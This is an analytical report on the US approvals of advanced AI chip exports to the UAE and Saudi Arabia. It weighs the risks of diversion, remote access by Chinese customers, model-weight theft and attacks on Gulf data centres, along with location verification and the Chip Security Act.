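# How policy analysts weigh the Gulf AI chip deals against security and human-rights risks

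## The Gulf chip deals and what is publicly known of their terms

The Gulf AI chip deals are agreements that the United States has made since May 2025 to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy large numbers of advanced American AI chips. The chips, mostly designed by Nvidia, go into data centres and provide compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. The main buyers are two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The United States had earlier restricted such sales because it feared that China would obtain the chips or gain use of them. Analysts disagree about whether conditions on the sales can contain that risk, and rights advocates question whether the sales should happen at all.

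Much of the debate is among a few American institutions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) are Washington think tanks for defence and foreign policy. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace studies international affairs and has a technology programme. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that works largely for the US government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University. Brookings covers public policy in general, the Institute for Progress covers innovation policy, and the Middle East Institute covers the region.

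Some Washington think tanks take money from Gulf governments, and the UAE embassy sponsored a study trip for US think-tank staff in December 2025. Such ties are a reason to check an argument more carefully, but they don't refute it. A funder can influence which questions an institute studies and which findings it leaves out, even if everything the institute publishes is true. Whoever paid for the work, readers can check a claim about how many chips a campus can hold with arithmetic, and a claim about a licence against the text of the rule.

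### Why AI chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, makes the official case for controlling these chips in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It fears that an adversary with enough compute could develop more effective weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and run cyber-espionage and disinformation campaigns. China is the main concern. BIS has widened its chip controls unevenly since October 2022, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

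The Gulf chip deals raise security concerns because a Chinese company can still end up using chips sold to Abu Dhabi. Someone can ship the chips onward, which is called diversion, or rent out access to them over a network without moving them.

An export licence is permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer. BIS can refuse it, cap the number of chips or attach conditions. After delivery, passing a chip to another country or another local company can also need permission. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, Carnegie fellows Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) wrote that Washington could require a buyer to cut its ownership ties to China and Russia, remove Huawei equipment, meet American cybersecurity standards, report regularly where its chips are, and stop Chinese customers from training advanced models remotely. They consider the threat of refusing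 future licences the strongest means of enforcement, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years.

How strictly BIS treats a country depends on its Country Group. Group A:5 covers close allies, D:4 countries under tighter review, and D:5 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a more elaborate scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers, with the Gulf states in the middle. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, a foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027. Analysts use the H100, an older Nvidia chip, as a unit of compute. Trusted US companies could each have placed up to 7% of their compute in any one middle-tier country.

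The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, though BIS formally removed it only in November 2026. Even without it, older rules still required a licence for every chip sale to the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

### The announcements of May 2025

On 15 May, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the US and UAE governments presented plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre, and American companies would operate the data centres. The computing power was for US hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon) and approved cloud providers, with know-your-customer checks on users. The UAE promised to invest in American data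 centres at least as large as its own.

The deal's best-known number has weaker support. Malay Mail (2025) carried a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, of a preliminary agreement for 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, possibly until 2030, with 100,000 of them going to G42. Reuters noted in *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, carried by KSL, that the White House and Commerce statements did not mention wider access to chips. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, which is four short paragraphs long, contains no chip numbers or licence conditions.

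In Saudi Arabia, Humain was to start with 18,000 chips, and company announcements pointed to hundreds of thousands over five years.

### The approvals of November 2025 and their scale

Six months passed before Washington approved any large purchase. On 19 November 2025, the US Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s) (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not list. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). G42's Talal Al Kaissi told Semafor that the Abu Dhabi campus would need "a lot more" than G42's 35,000 (*Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more*, 2025).

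Lennart Heim of RAND estimated that 5 gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2025) reported. That is 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At 500,000 chips a year, the campus would take five years to fill, even if every imported chip went there. At G42's reported 100,000 a year, it would take 25 years. The 35,000 chips of November 2025 are 1.4% of the 2.5 million.

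The share is slightly higher when measured by power, because the approved model draws more. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026), by Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and a co-author, estimates that 35,000 of these chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre, which is 2% of 5 gigawatts. Each chip therefore accounts for nearly 2.9 kilowatts.

In 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy offered rough thresholds for how many chips would be dangerous to export if the aim is to keep frontier AI development in the United States. They judged tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would put Gulf companies on the way to frontier-scale data centres, and more than a million for one company by 2027 could be enough for the largest training cluster in the world. They count a GB200, the model before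 the GB300, as about 2.5 H100s. If a GB300 is counted at the same rate, each November approval is worth about 90,000 H100-equivalents, well below the 400,000 threshold.

Epoch AI, which tracks data centres, projects in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that the first gigawatt of the campus will hold about 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, with G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user. The projection relies on a satellite image from November 2025, and as of 18 November 2026 Epoch still listed the site's working capacity as zero.

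### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS took the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4 and put it in A:5. The text, which appeared four days later as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), is narrower than much of the commentary on it. BIS was enforcing its licence requirement for the most advanced chips only in certain groups, D:4 among them, and for companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. Leaving D:4 would therefore have opened the whole UAE to licence-free sales. BIS kept a separate licence requirement for the country and exempted these buyers:

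- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

A sale is exempt from licensing only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Other companies can apply to join, and the Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investor, still needs licences, though BIS has said it will look favourably on MGX's applications.

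G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April date or apply again to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS did not define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

Phillips-Robins and his co-authors wrote in Just Security that the rule gives the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced US AI technology. That is a fair description for those buyers, at least until April, but not for an unlisted Emirati company. More importantly, they point out that Washington had imposed its security requirements and its limits on Chinese remote access through licences, so a purchase that needs no licence carries neither. The rule also sets no limit on the number of chips. It does not address the chips G42 had already received under the November licence,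 which they describe as only a "first batch" of unstated size.

Some controls remain. BIS can still require a licence for prohibited end uses and end users, knowingly dealing in diverted goods is still banned, and a November 2026 rule restricts large-scale remote access by Chinese companies anywhere. Al Kaissi, now chief executive of Core42, rejects the criticism altogether, saying that the upgrade will strengthen AI security and that some of the commentary has been "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

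Saudi Arabia does not appear in the rule. Humain keeps its 2025 approval but needs a licence for anything beyond it. In October 2026 the company announced plans with Nvidia for around 27,000 chips, fewer than the 35,000 it already had permission to buy, and for larger deployments from mid-2027. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors expect Saudi Arabia and Israel to seek the same terms as the UAE.

### The dispute over how the UAE won its approvals

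The November 2025 approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's royal owner, reportedly bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance with a digital currency from the Trump-linked firm World Liberty Financial, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

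The order of events doesn't establish an exchange of favours, and Just Security's contributors write only that the ties "may also have helped". Published sources offer other explanations. Commerce reportedly held back the November licences until it had pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the July upgrade to the country's standing as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. In the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), the institute's Mohammed Soliman describes the November approvals as part of a deliberate policy of "Compute Diplomacy". Such a policy and a private interest could both have influenced the decisions. Secrecy about the terms makes it harder to tell, since outsiders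 can't compare what the UAE received with what it gave.

### Which of the Carnegie questions have a public answer

In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy told readers to judge the deals by how many chips are involved, who benefits, what security measures apply and what concessions are made. Under these headings, they asked more specific questions about control over use, security information, remote users and penalties.

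| Question | What is public by early December 2026 | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips? | 35,000 each in November 2025; no ceiling for listed UAE buyers since July 2026 | Yes |
| Who gets them? | The list of exempt UAE buyers, and Humain; not how the chips divide among them | Partly |
| Who has final authority over their use? | A 2025 statement that American companies would operate the Abu Dhabi data centres | No |
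| What security information does Washington receive? | That "reporting requirements" came with the November approvals, but not their content | No |
| What may remote users in China do? | A promise of customer checks, and the general rule of November 2026; not the earlier licence limits | Partly |
| What follows a breach? | BIS's general powers; no penalties specific to the deals | Partly |
| What did the Gulf side concede? | Emirati investment in US data centres and a general promise to prevent diversion | Partly |

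Who has authority over the use of the chips has become less clear since 2025. Lutnick said that year that American companies would run the data centres, but the July rule lets G42 and the UAE government receive chips in their own right and does not require an American operator. The Just Security article found no new Emirati security commitments in return for the upgrade and no visible change in the UAE's relations with China or Russia.

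Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had advised against any deal that left Washington without the information and leverage to cut off chips after a violation. Washington can still withhold Humain's next licence, and its leverage over G42 is the expiry date of 6 April 2027, which BIS can change by giving notice.

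## Judging the security risks of chips in the Gulf

The significance of Washington's decision to give up licences for G42 depends on what could go wrong with the chips. Critics warn of smuggling to China, Chinese customers using the chips through the cloud, theft of AI models, loss of American leverage and attacks on the data centres. Only the attacks have happened in full public view, and analysts must judge the other risks from partial evidence.

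Much of the argument goes back to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, published in January 2025, four months before the deals. Its four researchers, among them Georgia Adamson of CSIS and Lennart Heim of RAND, had toured a G42 data centre and interviewed Emirati officials on a trip that the UAE embassy helped to arrange. They thought Washington could support Microsoft's projects in the UAE but should be wary of endorsing the country's larger plans, and advised it to "proceed with caution" for now. The three data centres that G42 was building for Microsoft totalled 160 megawatts, about a thirtieth of the capacity of the campus that the two governments announced that May.

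### Smuggling

The simplest way for the chips to reach China is for a buyer in the Gulf, or a shell company posing as one, to take delivery and ship them on. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026), a paper for the New Lines Institute in Washington, describes the UAE as a key transshipment point for smuggled AI chips, citing a Reuters report. Shell companies have deceived larger firms than a Gulf reseller. Janet Egan of CNAS told The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, that many chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reached Huawei through a shell company.

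Egan still thinks smuggling "can be pretty well managed". Inspectors can count chips, and tracking technology could show whether one has left the country. Smuggling is probably easier to prevent when the chips are on one campus than when they are sold to scattered buyers, since it would be hard to remove racks of servers unnoticed. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who championed the deals, called for a "trust-but-verify" approach. In The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race*, a White House spokeswoman spoke of "strong protections" against diversion, but Adamson said in the same round of interviews that nobody had yet worked out what verification would involve.

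Hussain still wants to ease controls on the UAE. He would put trackers in the chips and base the country's next allotment on the number of suspected diversions. The UAE already has the Gulf's only export-control system for dual-use goods, and his scheme would give it a reason to police its own traders. But the count would include only detected diversions, so a country with lax inspections could appear compliant. The July 2026 rule also undercut the idea, because Washington no longer approves each purchase by the listed buyers and so cannot reduce their next shipment.

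### Chinese customers in the cloud

Egan finds cloud access "more concerning" than smuggling because a developer can use chips without owning them. A Chinese company could set up or hire a firm in a third country, have that firm rent thousands of chips in Abu Dhabi, train a model on them and download the result. The chips would never leave the data center, so neither customs checks nor a count of the chips would reveal the arrangement. Egan worries most about training runs for frontier models, which need more chips than China can easily get at home.

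The physical security that G42 shows to visitors doesn't address remote access, because customers can log in without entering the building. Adamson toured one of the Emirati data centres and described many of its controls as robust, and operators bar Chinese nationals from entering many of the sites.

A check on who is really paying would stop such a customer. Egan noted in May 2025 that even American cloud companies had no legal duty to examine their customers in depth. They tend to learn about their biggest spenders through ordinary business, but Washington can't easily tell whether a foreign operator is doing the same. G42 told CSIS that it runs enhanced checks, especially on customers who train frontier models. One of its executives complained that compliance costs were driving customers to less strict competitors, which suggests that the controls were real and that G42 had a commercial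 reason to loosen them.

American hyperscalers were to operate about 80% of the compute going to the UAE, which supporters can cite in the deals' favor, but others would operate the remaining fifth, and hyperscalers also rent out their chips. Neither Egan nor Adamson cited a case of a Chinese company training a model on Gulf chips, so the worry is based on how hard such use would be to detect. BIS has issued a rule on Chinese remote access since those interviews, but it would be hard to apply to a shell company that hides its Chinese owner.

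### Theft of model weights

A trained model consists of its weights, so anyone who copies them has the model. One successful break-in could therefore do lasting harm that withholding chips afterwards wouldn't undo. Limiting Gulf data centres to inference (running finished models for users) would not remove the danger, because the weights have to be on the machines that run the model.

CSIS warned that hosting model weights abroad raises the risk of theft, especially where security is poor. G42 and Microsoft told CSIS researchers that the data centre they toured met normal American commercial standards, and the researchers found no evidence to the contrary. G42 said it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from a US government security catalogue. The researchers doubted that commercial-grade security would be enough to stop a determined state, even at data centres in the United States.

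So part of this risk is not specific to the Gulf. According to the Just Security article of July 2026, the location adds to the risk because the US government can see less there and has less legal authority and less room to act. Sam Winter-Levy of Carnegie, who co-wrote both that article and the CSIS study, told Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* that the risk of American intellectual property leaking to adversaries "remains very real". Neither he nor CSIS described an actual theft from a Gulf site.

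### What is documented about G42 and China

G42's own account confirms that it had ties to Chinese technology companies. A representative told CSIS that the company had sold its stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. G42 also said it had scrapped $1.7–2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, including Huawei equipment, though one representative admitted that much of it had already lost considerable value. Microsoft officials said their staff had seen the Huawei equipment being removed.

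However, Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the investments had passed to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, also oversees Lunate. The CSIS researchers thought this looked more like a reorganisation than a true divestment. They also noted that Lunate offers a fund holding shares in Alibaba and Xiaomi, but this is weaker evidence because the fund tracks an index.

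Other Gulf institutions continued to work openly with Chinese firms. In February 2024 the state-owned telecoms company e&, which had a 40% stake in the builder of Microsoft's Emirati data centres, signed an agreement with Huawei covering e&'s own data centres. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* adds that Abu Dhabi's government services platform ran on Tencent's cloud, that Huawei was helping the Saudi government build a data platform, and that Saudi Aramco's venture arm had joined a $400 million investment round in the Chinese AI company Zhipu. All this is evidence of how close the UAE and Saudi Arabia are to China, but not that anyone passed on American chips or models.

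The most serious allegations have the least public support. American officials have criticised links between G42's portfolio companies and Chinese military and intelligence firms, and Lawfare describes such links as "alleged". Just Security mentions G42's "reported ties to Huawei" and warnings from US intelligence agencies about the UAE's relationship with China, but gives no details of either. Intelligence agencies seldom publish their evidence, so the lack of public evidence doesn't clear G42. But outsiders can't test the claims and shouldn't treat them as established.

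Emirati officials are fairly open about wanting good relations with both the United States and China. One told CSIS that "decoupling is the right word" for sensitive technology such as AI, while a government strategist said that Emirati policymakers regarded a complete break with China as "anathema". Adamson (2025) took a more suspicious view in *The UAE’s Trump-Era AI Strategy* after 140 senior Emiratis visited China that February to discuss investment, including in emerging technologies. The delegation included representatives of Mubadala, a state fund that owns part of G42. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute finds much the same behaviour acceptable. He said in the Reuters report that KSL carried that the UAE was aligning with American standards "where it matters most", in compute, cloud services and chip supply, without abandoning China.

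### American leverage and the total supply of compute

Washington's bargaining power is greatest before the chips leave, because it can't easily get them back. Adamson therefore urged the Trump administration not to give up its leverage too soon. She suggested listing the security steps that would earn the UAE a better export category, so that the prospect of more chips would encourage it to distance itself from China. Lawfare proposed asking for specific concessions, such as limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI companies and a switch from Chinese to American cloud providers. The UAE has since received the better category without visibly making any such concession.

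Hosting compute also gives a country some power. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie paper, note that a government can tax and regulate the data centres on its soil. They compare large hosts to the oil exporters of OPEC, since a country with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm if it could credibly take that share offline. Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, questions whether anyone can become an "AI oil state" simply by building data centres. The Carnegie paper gives a reason for doubt, which is that the host still depends on foreign suppliers for new chips and updated models. Chips also lose value every year, unlike oil left in the ground. The UAE could cause an abrupt disruption, but over several years the supplier has more leverage.

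Soliman makes the main strategic case for selling in his memo for the Middle East Institute. He describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon" that whoever has the most computing power will win, so he argues that the United States should add Gulf capacity to its own. He also wants Washington to publish its security requirements and set delivery timelines so that companies can plan. When approvals came slowly, Adamson saw "a certain level of hesitancy" about the partnership, according to Broadband Breakfast, while Soliman thought uncertainty in American policy was the bigger problem.

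His case depends on whether chips sent to the Gulf add to the total in use. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* asks what would otherwise have happened to them. If the supply of advanced chips is essentially fixed and American companies can afford to buy all of it, a chip in Abu Dhabi is one fewer in Texas. But if American sites lack the electricity to run more chips, Gulf power adds capacity that would not otherwise exist. Phillips-Robins and colleagues provide some support for the second view, quoting Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that his biggest problem was power rather than a glut of compute.

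Emirati electricity is limited too. A forecast cited by CSIS puts the UAE's generating capacity in 2030 at 26.6 gigawatts and its use at 21.2, leaving barely enough for the 5-gigawatt campus. Capacity could exceed the forecast, which predates the campus, because the UAE builds power stations quickly. But the Gulf states together generated only about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States, so they are at most a useful supplement.

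Egan's position is between the two camps. She wants the United States to export compute because countries rarely abandon such infrastructure once they have it. But she would keep the world's largest data centres in America, where she thinks the capabilities most important to national security should first appear.

### Would Huawei take the market?

Supporters often add that if America refuses to sell, China will. CSIS heard versions of this argument from people with an interest in the sales. Microsoft executives said Chinese companies would have seized the chance to build the UAE's AI infrastructure. An Emirati official said Chinese technology was inferior but that his country had to get advanced technology from somewhere. Huawei was reportedly using the slow American approvals to argue that the United States was unreliable.

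Production figures are evidence against the claim that China could supply the Gulf with large numbers of advanced chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, citing the Council on Foreign Relations and the Institute for Progress, estimate that China made only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and will make 1–2% as many in 2026. Chinese AI companies want those chips too, so any that Huawei sent to Abu Dhabi would reduce the supply at home.

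Hussain, who favours selling, agrees that the UAE has no other supplier of high-end chips, and sees this as a reason to expect it to cooperate on security. That is plausible, but hard to reconcile with the warning about Huawei. Washington can insist on conditions if the UAE has no alternative, but a threat to withhold chips won't secure much cooperation if the UAE can buy them elsewhere.

A weaker form of the argument still holds. Huawei has looked for Middle Eastern buyers for its older Ascend 910B chips, and a small sale could have diplomatic value out of proportion to its size. Chinese firms also compete in AI models, cloud services and telecoms, where a shortage of chips holds them back less. Emirati officials told CSIS they were willing to give up Chinese AI mainly because they believed America was ahead. CSIS's researchers thought the UAE might turn back to China if that changed, as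 it had done with 5G networks.

Microsoft officials responded that customers who build on American systems find it hard to leave. The researchers were sceptical, because G42 was already buying from the smaller American chip companies Cerebras and Qualcomm and was writing software so that its customers needn't care whose chips they use. A company that can switch among American suppliers could one day add a Chinese one.

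### Attacks on the sites

In March 2026, during the US-Iran war, Iranian forces struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Banking services, payment platforms and consumer apps went offline across the region, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*, and an internal memo described both countries' cloud regions as "hard down". In July, Just Security reported that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March and that missiles had hit its Bahrain sites again after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had released a video threatening the Abu Dhabi campus.

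These attacks gave China nothing, but they exposed another risk of putting data centres in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the United States has spent heavily to bring chipmaking home from one geopolitical hotspot, and they see little sense in moving data centres to another.

Investors have not pulled out. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* found that state-backed Emirati firms were still working on the campus. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* reported in March that investors expected the UAE to stay active in AI, partly by building elsewhere. G42 already had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE. Its American capacity is reassuring about G42's business, but less reassuring about the safety of sites in the Gulf.

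The Carnegie paper also estimates how the war affects the economics of data centres. Its model compares the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, counting construction, chips, power, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus a resale value. Speed matters most. A year's delay costs an American site about $543 million, or 5.5% of its value. Before the war, the UAE needed about 22 months to get a site running and the United States 24, which helped the UAE rank first. The paper then adds two war scenarios.

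| Scenario | Extra delay | Rise in non-IT construction costs | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | Value of a UAE site compared with a US one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

Even a short war eliminates the UAE's advantage. But the margins are small, and the authors have only moderate to low confidence in their timelines outside the United States. They also assume that a data centre earns the same everywhere. In their model, 5% more revenue raises its value by about 8.5%, so a modest difference in what Gulf customers pay could outweigh the UAE's pre-war lead. Saudi Arabia isn't among the ten countries.

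The war scenarios probably understate the damage, because they leave out the loss of a working site. At the model's prices, a 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Four months offline, roughly what Amazon's sites had suffered by July, would cost it almost $800 million in revenue while its chips kept ageing. The insurance assumption also looks low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a wartime price of $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that is a yearly rate and the owner insures the full value, that price is ten times what they assume for a short war.

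GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that a 100-megawatt site costs about the same overall in the UAE and the United States. Energy is cheaper in the United States, but construction is more expensive. The study leaves out the time it takes to connect to the grid, which is the UAE's main advantage in the Carnegie model. It suggests that American companies may be going to the UAE to get subsidies, to win business that their investment opens up, or to hedge against delays at home.

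## Choosing and checking conditions: location verification and US-run data centres

Conditions on a chip sale can make the chips harder to smuggle or rent to a Chinese customer that hides its identity, but they can't protect a data centre from missiles. BIS can still write such conditions into licences for Humain and most Emirati companies. G42 no longer needs licences, so any check on its new chips has to come from worldwide rules, Nvidia's terms of sale or Congress.

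### How a chip can show where it is

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip, because the signals may not reach the inside of a data centre and someone with about $200 of equipment can fake them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, recommends timing the chip's messages instead:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge that the chip's owner can't predict.
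2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key that it holds, so that another machine can't answer for it.
3. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the round trip took.
4. It repeats the exchange, perhaps 20 times, and keeps the fastest result, because congestion only adds delay.
5. That time sets the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark server gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 km. For a landmark in Abu Dhabi, that rules out China, which is more than 2,000 km away at its nearest point, but not Iran, whose mainland is a little over 200 km away and whose islands are closer. A round-trip limit of 1 millisecond, or 100 km, would exclude Iran too.

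Smugglers could lease a private fibre line to avoid the internet's usual detours. That would defeat a system that estimates distance from typical delays, but not one whose limit is already based on a straight fibre. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light does in fibre, so using them would extend the distance allowed by the 10-millisecond limit to 1,500 km, still well short of China.

A slow reply, on the other hand, proves very little. IAPS found that messages from Seoul took about as long to reach Shanghai as Bratislava, which is nine times farther away. Poor routing can therefore make a chip fail the test even when it is where it should be, and the tighter limit needed to exclude Iran would produce more of these false alarms. The remedy is to put landmarks close to the data centre and measure again. An unsigned follow-up design, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*,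 would flag a chip only if its readings were consistently suspicious over hours or days.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the timing method on rented chips. They had 169 public internet probes around the world contact a machine with a B200, discarded one physically impossible reading, and placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest probe received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine could be no more than 79 km from it. They could place an older V100 only within 270 km of its claimed site, because the nearest usable probe was farther away. In both cases the measurements ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. An earlier run on a machine in Sofia, with only 30 responding landmarks, could not rule out Reykjavik.

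Those errors are distances from the site the provider declared, which the researchers did not visit. Their method identifies a chip by tiny differences in the timing of its memory, whereas the IAPS proposal relies on a signed reply.

A smuggler who copied the key out of a chip could pass the location check by loading the key onto a machine near the landmark, while running the real chip in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to copy the key. They propose identifying chips by physical fingerprints instead. In small tests, they matched chips with up to 100% accuracy. Alpay and Alpay also told their chips apart perfectly, but they compared two different models. A smuggler would substitute a chip of the same model, which is harder to tell apart from the original.

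A chip that is in a crate, in a warehouse or disconnected also can't respond to a location check, and smugglers often divert chips before anyone installs them. IAPS would treat a missing response as a reason to investigate, which requires a register of the chips that should be responding. Even a perfect location check would not detect a Chinese customer remotely using a chip that had never left Abu Dhabi.

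### Inspections and recalls

When a chip stops responding to location pings, someone has to inspect the site. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive. Smugglers might still defeat them. A 2026 indictment alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to send chips to China and put dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in their place, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works.

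Avellar and Grunewald also suggest recalling chips at random. BIS would name a serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a US embassy or similar office. The sample needn't be large. If 350 of G42's 35,000 approved chips had left the country, a recall of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald would also start in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, not the Gulf.

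Pings are cheaper than inspections. The paper puts the cost of the software at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5–12.5 million a year. It proposes using pings for continuous checks and inspections for suspicious cases, which seems right for a campus that could eventually hold millions of chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a law to require location verification since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of House members introduced the Chip Security Act. The House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement. It presents tracking partly as a way to sell more chips, since better detection of smuggling could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries.

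The House Foreign Affairs Committee rewrote the bill in March 2026 and approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The new text requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable", but lets Commerce choose the mechanism. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. An attestation is only a signed promise, so Commerce could carry out the law without tracking any chips electronically.

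The committee also relaxed the timetable. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the bill, notes that the first deadline moved from 180 days to a year. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, and Commerce would no longer have to require them. Rehman also objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which chip owners could prepare for if the dates were predictable. Commerce could solve that problem by making the audits unannounced.

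The bill could matter a great deal for the UAE because the committee's text would restore a check on G42 that the July rule removed. The text covers advanced chips exported to any foreign country, whether or not the buyer needs a licence. The bill was close to passage in early December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet released the defence bill's final text, which will determine how much choice Commerce has.

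### What Nvidia says it can do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relayed his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster said the representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

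Foster has a reason to present the bill as practical, but other evidence supports him. Researchers had already demonstrated the ping method on Nvidia's H100 using ordinary Google Cloud servers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that uses server data and message delays to assess where chips are. This evidence makes it hard to call location verification infeasible, but it is fair to call it untested, since a demonstration on a cooperative machine doesn't show how the method would fare against an owner determined to cheat.

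Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool began as an optional service. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and produces records that BIS can audit. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due in Congress. Huang had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but at a Senate hearing the week of the announcement he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

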